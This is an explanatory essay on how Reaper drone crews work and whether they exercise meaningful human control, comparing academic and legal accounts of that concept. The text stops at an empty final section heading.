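# Human operators and meaningful human control in remotely piloted military aircraft

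## Remotely piloted aircraft and the people who operate them

A remotely piloted aircraft has no one aboard, and a person directs its flight through a data link. Armed forces use these aircraft mostly to watch the ground for hours, and some also carry missiles and bombs. The best known is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft made by the American company General Atomics. It has a wingspan of 66 feet, carries up to eight Hellfire missiles and can fly for 27 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. Carrying weapons shortens its endurance. TWZ's *MQ-9 Reaper Replacement Requirements Stress A Drone Cheap Enough To Risk Losing* lists more than 20 hours unarmed and more than 12 armed. Even 12 hours is longer than a normal shift, so several crews take turns on a single flight.

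Crews of remotely piloted aircraft see the battlefield through a camera and act on it over a radio signal. Diplomats, lawyers and officers have long disagreed about how much control this gives the crews. They often argue in terms of "meaningful human control", the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time, power and responsibility to govern a use of force. Much of the argument depends on ordinary facts about the job, such as who sees the video and who gives the order.

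### One mission in order

A Reaper crew works in a ground control station, a room or cabin with two consoles side by side. The pilot normally sits at the left console, and the sensor operator, who points the camera and the laser, sits at the right. Both can see camera video overlaid with flight data, and a separate display shows warnings about the aircraft. Users of the current station include the air forces of Italy, France, Spain and the Netherlands and the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates, according to sUAS News' *GA-ASI Adapts Ground Control Station To Fly MQ-9B* (2026). The rules described below, however, are American.

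For most of the Reaper's life, two crews have shared each flight. A launch crew at an airfield near the area of operations starts the engine, taxis and takes off over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight and typically reaches about 70 nautical miles. The launch crew climbs, switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands the aircraft to a mission crew, usually in the United States. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes this sequence as it ran when the older MQ-1 Predator was still in service. The satellite link adds a delay that makes landing by hand risky, so a separate crew is needed near the airfield.

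The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the manual for Reaper crews, requires the pilot taking over in a handover to know the condition of both the aircraft and the control station before accepting control. The launch crew may not take off with a known fault unless the mission crew has agreed to accept it.

The crew then spends a long period searching an area, following a vehicle or watching a house. The sensor operator steers a turret that holds infrared, daylight and low-light cameras and a laser that can measure range or mark a target. A single qualified pilot may operate the aircraft alone above 2,000 feet, except during phases of flight that the Air Force counts as critical. Once an hour the crew checks the fuel, oil, electrics, engine and data link, as well as the "emergency mission", the route the aircraft will follow on its own if the link breaks. Crews change over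 one seat at a time so that someone is always watching, and each newcomer gets a briefing. A pilot who takes over an hour before a strike therefore knows about earlier events mainly from that briefing and from whoever stayed in the other seat.

If a strike follows, the crew must first positively identify the target. Releasing a weapon requires both the master arm switch and the trigger, and the crew must leave both off until it intends to fire. The pilot manoeuvres into position, announces the arming aloud and pulls the trigger. With a laser-guided weapon, the sensor operator holds the laser spot on the target until impact. The Air Force allows only sensor operators who are qualified or completing their training to do this, so a spare pilot cannot. Afterwards the crew assesses the damage and turns the camera on its own aircraft to check the weapon stations. At the end of the mission, the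 crew flies the aircraft back towards the airfield, and the launch crew takes over again to land it.

The Air Force is now removing the launch crew's role in flying the Reaper. According to an older fact sheet from the 178th Wing, an Air National Guard unit, a forward team handles take-off and a crew in the United States handles "the remainder of the mission". In Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), the crew in the United States handles "the entire mission". The change is due to automatic take-off and landing by satellite. As Munguia explains in *SLR*, a distant crew can now start, taxi, launch and land a Reaper, which keeps aircrew and equipment out of places under threat. The autopilot can take off and land by itself, but the Air Force still requires a human crew for safety of flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.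 People also remain at the airfield to maintain and load the aircraft.

Nor does the distant crew have to be in uniform. D'Urso (2026), in *GA-ASI Opens Remote Split Operation Facility to Remotely Fly MQ-9s for AFRICOM*, reports that General Atomics opened a site in North Dakota on 30 October 2026. From there the company flies Reapers that it owns on missions for US Africa Command. (The Reaper itself may be on its way out. The Air Force lost dozens in Iran and wants something simpler and cheaper, as Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement* reports.)

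### Who knows what, and who may decide it

The 919th Special Operations Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper* describes a basic crew of a pilot who commands the mission and an enlisted sensor operator who works the sensors, joined by a mission coordinator when required. The pilot has flight instruments, video, a radio and a text chat with other units. Within the orders for the mission, the pilot chooses the route and altitude and decides whether to continue after an equipment failure and how many people may be in the room.

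The sensor operator has the closest view of whatever the camera is pointing at, but has narrower authority than the pilot. On a bad landing approach, the sensor operator calls for a go-around. In a strike, the role matters more than its rank suggests. A laser-guided missile follows the laser spot, so moving the spot moves the point of impact. While the missile is in flight, the sensor operator has the last human control over where it lands. Before an attack, crews following the U.S. Air Force briefing guide discuss options to abort or shift.

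The mission intelligence coordinator talks to the unit that the aircraft is supporting and tells the crew about threats, weather and terrain, but does not fly the aircraft or point the camera. According to Clausen, the coordinator is in the ground control station with the crew at the start of the flight.

Screeners are intelligence analysts who watch the same live video from another site and report what it shows. They have no command authority, but their reports can determine what everyone else believes the video shows. Clausen, writing for an Air Force public affairs office, says they can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, though this must depend on height, light and angle. According to a synopsis on the bookseller Blackwell's website, a study of Predator and Global Hawk operations found that aircrews and analysts do not plan or debrief missions together and rarely know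 one another. A crew may therefore have to weigh a screener's judgement without knowing how reliable that screener usually is.

When troops are on the ground, a joint terminal attack controller speaks for them. The controller is a service member qualified to direct aircraft in attacks near friendly forces and to clear those aircraft to release weapons. The controller knows where the troops are and what they are facing, but cannot always see the target directly.

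The crew works under commanders. An air operations centre decides where the aircraft goes and what kind of mission it flies, and it can change both in mid-flight. A commander holds the authority to approve a strike, at a level that depends on the theatre's rules of engagement. That commander may have intelligence the crew has never seen, such as intercepted calls or an informant's report. A legal adviser can tell the commander whether a proposed strike fits the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander gives the order. Deptula (2017), in *Consolidating the Revolution*, writes that lawyers join such decisions "at times", implying that they do not always take part. Deptula is a retired Air Force general and an advocate for these aircraft, so he has little reason to understate the legal oversight.

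### Which decisions belong to the crew

Duray (2019), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, describes a strike in which the crews' decisions are unusually easy to distinguish from their orders. Intelligence had located a training camp in a narrow canyon, where nearly a hundred men gathered in two groups a few miles apart. Planners asked for bombers, then for fighters, and settled on four Reapers only when neither was available. The target and the choice of aircraft were already decided when they reached the crews, as was the final clearance, which the responsible authority gave just before weapons release.

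In between, the crews acted at their own discretion. They worked out headings and timing, divided the targets among themselves, and hit the two groups with two bombs and four missiles within a second of each other. They also ran the follow-up attacks. In one of these, a crew fired at people it had never seen, relying entirely on another crew that was tracking them and supplied the laser guidance.

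Shared knowledge made a measurable difference that day. Two of the crews had planned together and could talk over an intercom, and one of them fired its four missiles in three attacks in under seven minutes. The fourth crew, from a squadron elsewhere, joined late and did not coordinate a strike with the others until two hours after the first bombs fell.

Duray calls this hands-off approach by commanders "somewhat rare". More often, he says, senior officers watching the live video give in to the temptation of "reach-in" and start directing details that the crew would otherwise settle. Duray is an Air Force officer who wants crews to have more latitude, and frustration may lead him to exaggerate, but he would have little reason to complain if commanders usually left crews alone.

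Time pressure can also reduce the crew's role in a strike. In a second case that Duray describes, planners meant to kill a man on a motorcycle after he left the main road and before he reached a courtyard with civilians in it. The firing crew would have to release its missile within seven seconds of first seeing him. Other people had chosen the man, the place and the method after long study, so the crew could only confirm and fire, or hold.

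Crews can be given orders even about how to fly the aircraft. In June 2020 a Reaper over Africa developed a severe fuel leak, and its crew crashed it into the ground as hard as possible so that nobody could recover it. The crew was acting on orders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *214th Attack Squadron Mission Control Element*. Although a pilot in command has wide authority over an aircraft's safety, the decision to destroy this one was not the crew's.

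### How much the software does

Between flying by hand and leaving everything to a machine lies supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while software carries out the task. The usual yardstick comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1978 they set out ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles. Five of the ten are enough for an aircraft:

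- **Level 1:** the pilot makes every decision and carries it out.
- **Level 4:** software suggests one course of action, such as a route around bad weather.
- **Level 5:** software flies the suggested route if the pilot approves.
- **Level 6:** software will fly the route unless the pilot vetoes it within a set time.
- **Level 10:** software decides and acts, and the pilot has no say.

Debates about weapons often use a coarser vocabulary of three terms. A person is *in the loop* if the software needs their approval for each action, *on the loop* if they can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, and *out of the loop* if they can neither approve nor stop an action.

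The Reaper has no single level on such a scale because each task has its own, which can change during a flight. The placings below are approximate, since Sheridan and Verplank did not have this aircraft in mind.

| Task | What the software does | What the person does | Level | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | Displays aiming and weapon data | Identifies the target, arms, pulls the trigger, holds the laser | Close to 1 | In |
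| Searching with the camera | Steadies the picture | Decides where to look and what the picture means | Close to 1 | In |
| Planning a route with 2019 control software | Generates a route to a requested target | Selects the request | 4 to 5 | In |
| Automatic landing | Flies the approach and touches down | Starts it, watches, can order a go-around | 5 at the start, then nearer 6 | On |
| Flying after a lost link | Follows the emergency mission | Nothing until the link returns | 10 | Out |

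The last row needs a qualification. Bentley (2022) explains in *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* that a Reaper that loses communications flies to a preprogrammed area and stays there until a crew regains control. Nobody can intervene in the meantime, but a pilot chose the route beforehand, and the U.S. Air Force requires pilots to keep revising it for weather, terrain, threats and restricted airspace.

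The control software in the third row comes from General Atomics and includes a route planner from another supplier. According to Unmanned Systems Technology (2019), a user on the ground requests pictures of a place through a map, the person managing the aircraft selects the request, and the route planner works out a safe route. One pilot can look after several aircraft this way. For a strike, or for surveillance where things are changing quickly, the pilot hands the aircraft to a dedicated crew in its own ground control station. General Atomics tested this arrangement in flight in North Dakota (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2019). The system is thus designed to move an aircraft from supervisory control to something close to manual control for these missions.

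Terms such as "in the loop" describe only where a person's approval falls in the sequence of events. A pilot is in the loop whether they have seven seconds to confirm a motorcyclist as a target or have watched the same house for three weeks.

### Remote control, autonomy and the word "drone"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition does not depend on how far the weapon is from its operators. The Phalanx gun on many warships can, in its automatic mode, detect an incoming missile and fire at it with the ship's crew a few metres away. A Reaper can be 7,000 miles from its pilot and can land itself in fog, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose its targets and a person pulls the trigger.

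Air forces dislike the word "drone" because it blurs this difference. In military usage a drone is a flying target for gunnery practice, and Deptula objects that the word suggests a degree of autonomy these aircraft do not have. The US Air Force dropped "unmanned" because people took it to mean that nobody was in control. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes much the same distinction. An "unmanned aircraft" may be under remote control or may follow a programme without intervention, while a "remotely piloted aircraft" has a pilot at a remote station.

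The objection accurately describes who chooses the targets, but it also suits air forces, which would like the public to picture trained crews. It is weaker than it looks, because the study in which Deptula insists on how much human work these aircraft require also recommends automating landing, the control of several aircraft at once and video analysis. The Air Force has since automated landing.

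In everyday speech, "drone" now often means a much smaller aircraft. A first-person-view drone is light, usually has four rotors, and is flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the view from its nose. Both sides have used them in enormous numbers in Ukraine, commonly with an explosive charge that detonates when the pilot flies the drone into its target. These drones are also remotely piloted, but their crews otherwise have little in common with the Reaper's. The pilot typically sits within some kilometres of the target, often in a cellar or dugout and within reach of enemy fire. One companion may watch video from a separate surveillance drone and give directions while another prepares the charges. A flight lasts minutes, and an officer watching the same surveillance video at a nearby command post often approves the attack.

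## What meaningful human control means and whether remote crews have it

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. The group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013 and released a policy paper the same day, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). That paper, *Killer Robots* (2013), called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

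The word "meaningful" was important in the demand for meaningful human control because the British government already maintained that people would always control its weapons, and a government could keep that promise by putting someone in front of a button. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control had to mean more than pressing a button "when instructed by a computer".

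The campaigners had autonomous weapons in mind, and few people in the debate worried about Reapers. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for an American think tank, describes drones as having a person in control of any weapons use at all times. But the definitions require more than a person firing the weapon. They also cover what that person knows, understands and can prevent, and a remote crew may or may not meet those requirements.

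### From a slogan to conditions

In 2013 the advocacy group Article 36 named three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the target was proposed, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

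A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an allied campaign group, proposed a much stricter standard. Commanders would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, the ability to react to any changes since the planning, time to deliberate, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly anyone has ever fought like this. Soldiers with catapults did not know everything about where the stone would land and could not call it back after launching it. If nearly every weapon in history fails to meet a definition, the definition cannot show what is new about autonomous ones. Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to the committee's "full" awareness.

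Their own version has three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They count this as a failure of meaningful human control because the person has no idea what each shot is for. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an enemy too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot to be in control because the pilot weighs the sensor data against other knowledge and judges whether to fire. By this reasoning, seeing the target only on a screen does not rule out meaningful control for Reaper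 crews.

In an April 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 added to Horowitz and Scharre's list. The paper appears in Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016). Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* merges the two sets of elements. The merged list has two items that Horowitz and Scharre's three components lack: the system must be predictable, transparent and reliable, and people must be able to act and intervene in time.

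It is still unclear what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noted in 2014 that others were repeating the phrase without Article 36's reference to individual attacks. Without that reference, the phrase could equally mean control over a weapon system or over the system's critical functions. The distinction matters because an air force can have excellent control of its Reapers and still carry out a strike that nobody involved properly understood.

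In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, look for a principle behind the lists. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting from a phobia fails the first condition, because even a strong reason to act differently would have no effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include any software, devices and organisation between a person and the final effect, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

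*Tracking* requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. For the facts, they adapt a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be "children are present at the target", and let M be the method an officer uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

- If P were false, M would not lead the officer to believe P.
- If P were true, M would lead the officer to believe P.

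Being right on one occasion is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An officer can likewise be right by luck that a building is empty. Tracking also has a moral component. If the officer learned of the children and no longer wanted to attack, the attack would have to change accordingly.

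*Tracing* requires that one can follow the outcome back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of what the system does. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is in no state to drive well at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. A pilot who cannot prevent a failure in the air may likewise be responsible for it because they skipped a check on the ground. If the pilot did the check, a designer or mechanic may be responsible instead.

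### Five tests

Together these accounts yield five questions that one can ask about a particular attack:

- Knowledge of the target and its surroundings: would the people deciding notice if the facts were different?
- Understanding of the system: do they know what the weapon and its software will do, including in unusual conditions?
- Time: can they think about this attack before it happens?
- Power to stop: can someone refuse, and does the refusal take effect?
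- Responsibility: is there an identifiable person who understood enough to answer for the result fairly?

The fourth test covers only the period before release because, as Horowitz and Scharre rightly note, most weapons cannot be stopped afterwards. The word "fairly" in the fifth test comes from a warning by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A state can always name a responsible officer, but it is unjust to blame someone who lacked knowledge or opportunity, and courts may refuse to.

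### Three attacks

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes a routine bombing mission. She studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The pilot of an F-16, a crewed fighter, has to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target.

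The pilot then mainly has to fly to the area from which the bombs can reach the coordinates. A computer suggests the best moment, the pilot presses the release switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal analysis. When the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need further approval in the air. Afterwards the pilot may be able to confirm only that the bombs hit, leaving others to assess the damage.

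In a hypothetical case, a Reaper crew has watched a house for several hours and receives an order to strike it. The weather is clear, the data link works and the missile is laser-guided.

The third case, also fictional, opens an essay by Trabucco, a specialist in international law, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. In the near future, a Reaper's software detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operators get an alert and a request to authorise a strike. Three seconds before the best conditions for the strike end, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without having received a yes or a no, and six noncombatants die.

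| Test | F-16 pilot | Reaper crew | West Point operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Only what the briefing contained | Good for people outdoors, poor for people indoors | What the alert shows |
| Understanding | Good | Good for the aircraft and the missile | Doubtful |
| Time | Ample on the ground | Hours, though the end may be rushed | About fourteen seconds |
| Power to stop | Can decline to release, with nothing new to prompt it | Can hold fire | Apparently, by refusing at once |
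| Responsibility | Pilot for the release, staff and commander for the target | Pilot for the release, commander for the order | Mainly whoever let the software fire without an answer |

Nozick's conditionals show how the F-16 pilot's knowledge differs from the Reaper crew's. If a family took shelter in the compound after the staff approved it as a target, the pilot would still believe that it held only soldiers, so the pilot's method does not track whether civilians are present, even on a night when there are none. The Reaper crew's method is better but unreliable, because the video would probably show children who play in the yard but would not show children who have been asleep indoors since before the camera arrived.

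Watching people for a long time can also mislead a crew. Schwarz cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who argues that drone operators construct a story about the people they observe, then interpret ambiguous details to fit it and overlook the gaps. More video improves a crew's knowledge only if the crew would still recognise evidence against the story. Even then, the video rarely shows who someone is, and the crew usually has to take the commander's word for it.

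In the West Point case, much depends on how the software treats silence. The operator received what looked like a request for permission, which would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the software went ahead because nobody had refused in time, which is level 6. An operator who knew this could have refused immediately and thought about it afterwards, but the power to stop the software was of very little use to one who didn't. If an unanswered request had lapsed instead, the same slow and uncertain operator would have prevented six deaths by doing nothing.

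A quick answer might not have been well informed either. Trabucco points out that people may respond differently to a display that gives a 95 per cent probability of enemy forces than to one that stresses the 5 per cent chance of a mistake. Both displays present the same facts, so a good part of the decision may rest with whoever designed the screen.

The two cases show that being aboard the aircraft is neither sufficient nor necessary for control. The F-16 pilot is far closer to the target than the Reaper crew but knows less about what is happening there, and the Reaper crew does reasonably well on every test from another continent. The comparison is somewhat tilted in the Reaper's favor, because Ekelhof picked a cloudy night for the F-16 and the invented Reaper crew has clear skies. But this too suggests that control depends on weather, sensor, weapon and briefing, since on a clear day,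 with a camera pod and a laser-guided bomb, the same F-16 pilot could look at the target before releasing the weapon.

Wood (2026) concludes that distance, whether physical, temporal or emotional, does not inherently undermine meaningful control. But a remote crew depends entirely on a camera and a data link, and the limits or failure of either can deprive the crew of that control in practice.

### Control spread across many people

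Ekelhof uses the F-16 case to argue that control belongs to the military organisation as a whole, not to accuse pilots of lacking it. On this view, asking whether the pilot has control may be the wrong question. Some people set the objectives, while others develop and approve targets, estimate civilian harm, choose weapons or impose restrictions. Many of these decisions do not directly cause a weapon to be fired, and staff may approve a target before anyone has considered how to attack it. Ekelhof therefore proposes the term "distributed control". A treaty that assumed one final decision, made by whoever fires the weapon, would misdescribe ordinary practice and could weaken existing law.

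The main theories can accommodate most of this. Horowitz and Scharre allow one person to choose the target and another to release the weapon, each answering for their own part, as long as neither relies on others blindly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the reasons a system tracks may be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the operator. They also hold that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. For the F-16 pilot, this might mean asking how old the intelligence is.

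A process can involve many careful people and still fail the tests. In the F-16 case, the planners know about the target, but their information starts to go out of date as soon as they approve the strike. The pilot can stop the strike but has no newer information. Unless somebody keeps watching the compound and can reach the pilot, nobody has both current information and the power to stop. A Reaper strike is less exposed to this problem because the people watching and the people firing share a room. But a screener who doubts what the video shows is somewhere else, and so is the commander who knows why the house matters. It seems right to apply the five tests to the whole group, provided its members can tell one another what they know before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

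Trabucco extends human control even further, to the whole life of a weapon. Developers set the limits of the software's behaviour, and campaign planners decide whether to use the weapon in a given area. In the fictional strike, a planner had authorised the drone to attack in remote areas. The planner did exercise human control, but poorly, because the vehicle was seconds from people's homes.

With so many contributors, each can blame another, which Trabucco calls the problem of many hands. Trabucco nevertheless gives little weight to Article 36's demand for accountability, because it matters only after an attack and does not affect how the weapon behaves. But accountability seems to matter before an attack too, since a planner who expects to answer for six deaths has good reason to find out in advance what the software does when nobody replies.

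### Whether the operator is still an agent

Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that a person using AI-enabled weapons is one element in a system of sensors, software and displays that shapes what they notice, which options they consider and how quickly they have to choose. Debates about weapons usually treat the operator instead as a free agent using a tool. Human control requires a capable moral agent, and Schwarz argues that working inside such a system weakens that agent, however control is divided.

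One of the three kinds of limit Schwarz describes is cognitive. It arises because people have two ways of reasoning, one slow and deliberate, the other fast and automatic. Fast and highly autonomous systems encourage automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. This limit includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and the habit of crediting an opaque machine with intentions and expertise.

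The epistemic limit is that an operator can find out little about the source of a recommendation. A soldier who gets a suspect order usually knows something about the commander's background and prejudices and may challenge the order, but has no comparable way to judge a classifier. Schwarz mentions studies in which the vision systems of autonomous vehicles detected pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. A person approving targets would need to know about such a flaw, and nothing on the screen would reveal it. The temporal limit is that some systems finish their work in seconds.

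Schwarz's objection applies only partly to a Reaper crew that has hours to watch an ordinary video feed, because time is hardly a constraint and there is no classifier to defer to. Gusterson's observation about filling gaps still applies, which suggests that some of the weakness Schwarz describes comes from judging strangers through a screen and does not depend on AI. The rest of the objection applies more strongly when software picks out objects in the video for the crew, as the Pentagon's Project Maven set out to do with drone footage in 2017.

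Schwarz relies on the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They disagree about what makes a decision process a person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a machine can be part of that process if people take responsibility for it, just as someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has to accept the result. Schwarz doubts that people can own a process that is opaque to them and steers their judgement.

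The coin example suggests that each side is right about a different kind of tool. People can probably take ownership of an unpredictable tool, such as a coin, if they understand what kind of device it is. It is much harder to see how they could take ownership of a tool they misunderstand, such as a wolf detector that really detects snow, so Schwarz's objection stands for tools of that kind.

Schwarz grants that training and long experience might overcome some of the cognitive limits. But frequent software updates change the system that the operator has learned to read. Schwarz doubts that people can have morally adequate control of AI-enabled weapons, but still values the legal concept of meaningful human control as a minimum safeguard and as an answer to those who call full autonomy inevitable.

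### Weapons that nobody watches

While Schwarz fears that a person in the loop may control nothing, Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can have meaningful control with nobody in or on the loop.

One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, launch it at night when farmers are at home, restrict its range and running time, or require more of its sensors to agree before it attacks. They make these choices before launch, and afterwards no one can intervene. Wood considers them in control because they know the weapon's weaknesses and have planned its use around them. Using a distinction from Sean Welsh, he argues that humans need to be in the "policy loop", where people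 set the rules, as distinct from the "firing loop", where the weapon executes them.

Wood also offers a counterexample to the tracking condition. A thermostat keeps his office at a set temperature. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit and could fall ill in a cold room, which is a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason. If Wood forgets to adjust it, he has failed his colleague, but he was still in control of the thermostat. Similarly, he says, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and exercises it with gross negligence.

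If shooting blindly counts as meaningful control, as in Wood's gun example, the word "meaningful" excludes very little. Someone can always be blamed, which matters, but the people in the line of fire are no safer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish causal control over a device from rational control, which responds to reasons, and they could reply that Wood has shown only causal control. Wood would answer that nobody ever fully controls outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. Both positions are coherent, but they serve different purposes. Wood's mainly ensures that someone can be held responsible, while the tracking condition also aims to prevent the wrong attack.

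Wood's objection to requiring human control over "individual attacks" is half right. A rule that required live human control over each attack would outlaw some missile defences that armed forces have used for decades without much controversy. But he also claims that it would threaten ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads, because each impact could count as an attack. Article 36's 2013 paper had already said, in a passage that Horowitz and Scharre reproduce, that one attack may include several target objects. On that account, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration.

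In a similar reply in 2024, which Wood quotes, Roff wrote that meaningful human control was never an argument for "direct physical control" and concerns processes and rules that humans create and govern. If so, much of the remaining disagreement is about how long rules made in advance remain adequate. Wood accepts that a longer delay between launch and impact requires more precautions, and he would probably rule out weapons that keep learning in the field. His anti-tank weapon, active for an hour at night over a known battlefield, might well pass the five tests if the power to stop it is required only before launch. A weapon that searched for one man in a town would probably fail the knowledge test, because too much about his surroundings could change after launch.

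Wood's distinction between "will-extending" and "will-offloading" systems matters more for drone crews. A weapon extends the will of users who have decided what they want and understand the weapon well enough to achieve it. Software that recommends targets can instead offload the user's will, even if a human makes every final choice, because the recommendation comes first and frames everything the person then considers. Wood and Schwarz largely agree on this, but Wood also concludes that someone who merely defers to a machine's advice can have less control than someone who carefully limits an autonomous weapon and then releases it. A Reaper crew that strikes whatever a program nominates, with no means of questioning it, would have about as little control as the person who presses a button when the light comes on.

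### Command instead of control

Negotiators at the United Nations have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political, according to Wood. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control". They take the term "meaningful human command" from Devitt, who used it in 2023 for instructions prepared in advance, modelled on the directives patients leave about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base it instead on the military practice of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. The machine would receive its orders in the same form.

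Their case against "control" is largely practical. They define it as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Such control requires a reliable data link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows machines whose main advantage is speed. It also fits poorly with armed forces that already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a robotic ground vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks a partly concealed route from three options and orders the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle takes it even though its message to the commander fails to get through. When the message later arrives, the commander approves. The researchers treat this as mission command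 working properly, since the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the commander's purpose.

They may well be right about an ambulance. If the vehicle carried a missile instead of a patient, the case would be uncomfortably similar to the West Point scenario, in which software also went ahead without an answer. A commander who disapproves of a detour can order the vehicle back, but disapproving of a strike afterwards can't undo the deaths it caused. A command model for weapons therefore has to specify which limits the machine may relax when the link fails, and it is hard to think of any limit on the use of force that it should be allowed to relax.

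The argument also depends on a narrow definition of control. By Horowitz and Scharre's three components, a trained pilot who knowingly launches a missile has meaningful control even if the missile has no link and nobody can recall it. Reaper crews already give orders in advance when they prepare the emergency mission the aircraft flies if it loses its link, but those orders cover only where the aircraft goes, not what it attacks.

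## What draft treaty texts and military rules require of operators

The rules that apply to a crew also depend on whether software decides what the aircraft attacks, rather than just where it goes. The law of armed conflict covers every attack from a remotely piloted aircraft, whoever or whatever picks the target. The proposed rules on autonomous weapons apply only where software selects and engages targets, so they don't cover the Reaper's ordinary strikes.

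Three principles of the law of armed conflict matter most to a crew, and all three apply however far the crew is from the target. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians.

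### What the law asks of the people who attack

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. This is the duty that bears most directly on a drone crew. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its Law of War Manual tells attackers to confirm that they are attacking the intended target.

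Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker gathers information about the target, judges how reliable it is, decides whether the law permits attacking that kind of target, and confirms that the particular target in view is of that kind. Sari calls the last task individuation. For example, an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still confirm that the vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher and not a civilian van.

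In a Reaper strike, the crew and the screeners gather the information and the commander decides whether the strike is lawful, but the crew does most of the individuation. The crew waiting for the man on the motorcycle had seven seconds to do it.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which may not include a pilot who carries out an order. But it also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it said it understood this second duty to apply only to people with the authority and the practical ability to stop the attack. A Reaper pilot normally has both until the weapon leaves the aircraft. After that, the sensor operator may still be able to divert a laser-guided missile, but the authority to do so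 could depend on what the crew agreed beforehand.

The law does not punish every mistake. Sari cites the appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime leader, in which the judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object from the information available. A crew that relied on a plausible but wrong report may have broken no rule, though its position would be weaker if it had doubts that another minute of watching would have settled. An order does not excuse a crew member who knows that the attack is unlawful.

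### When the software is the one selecting

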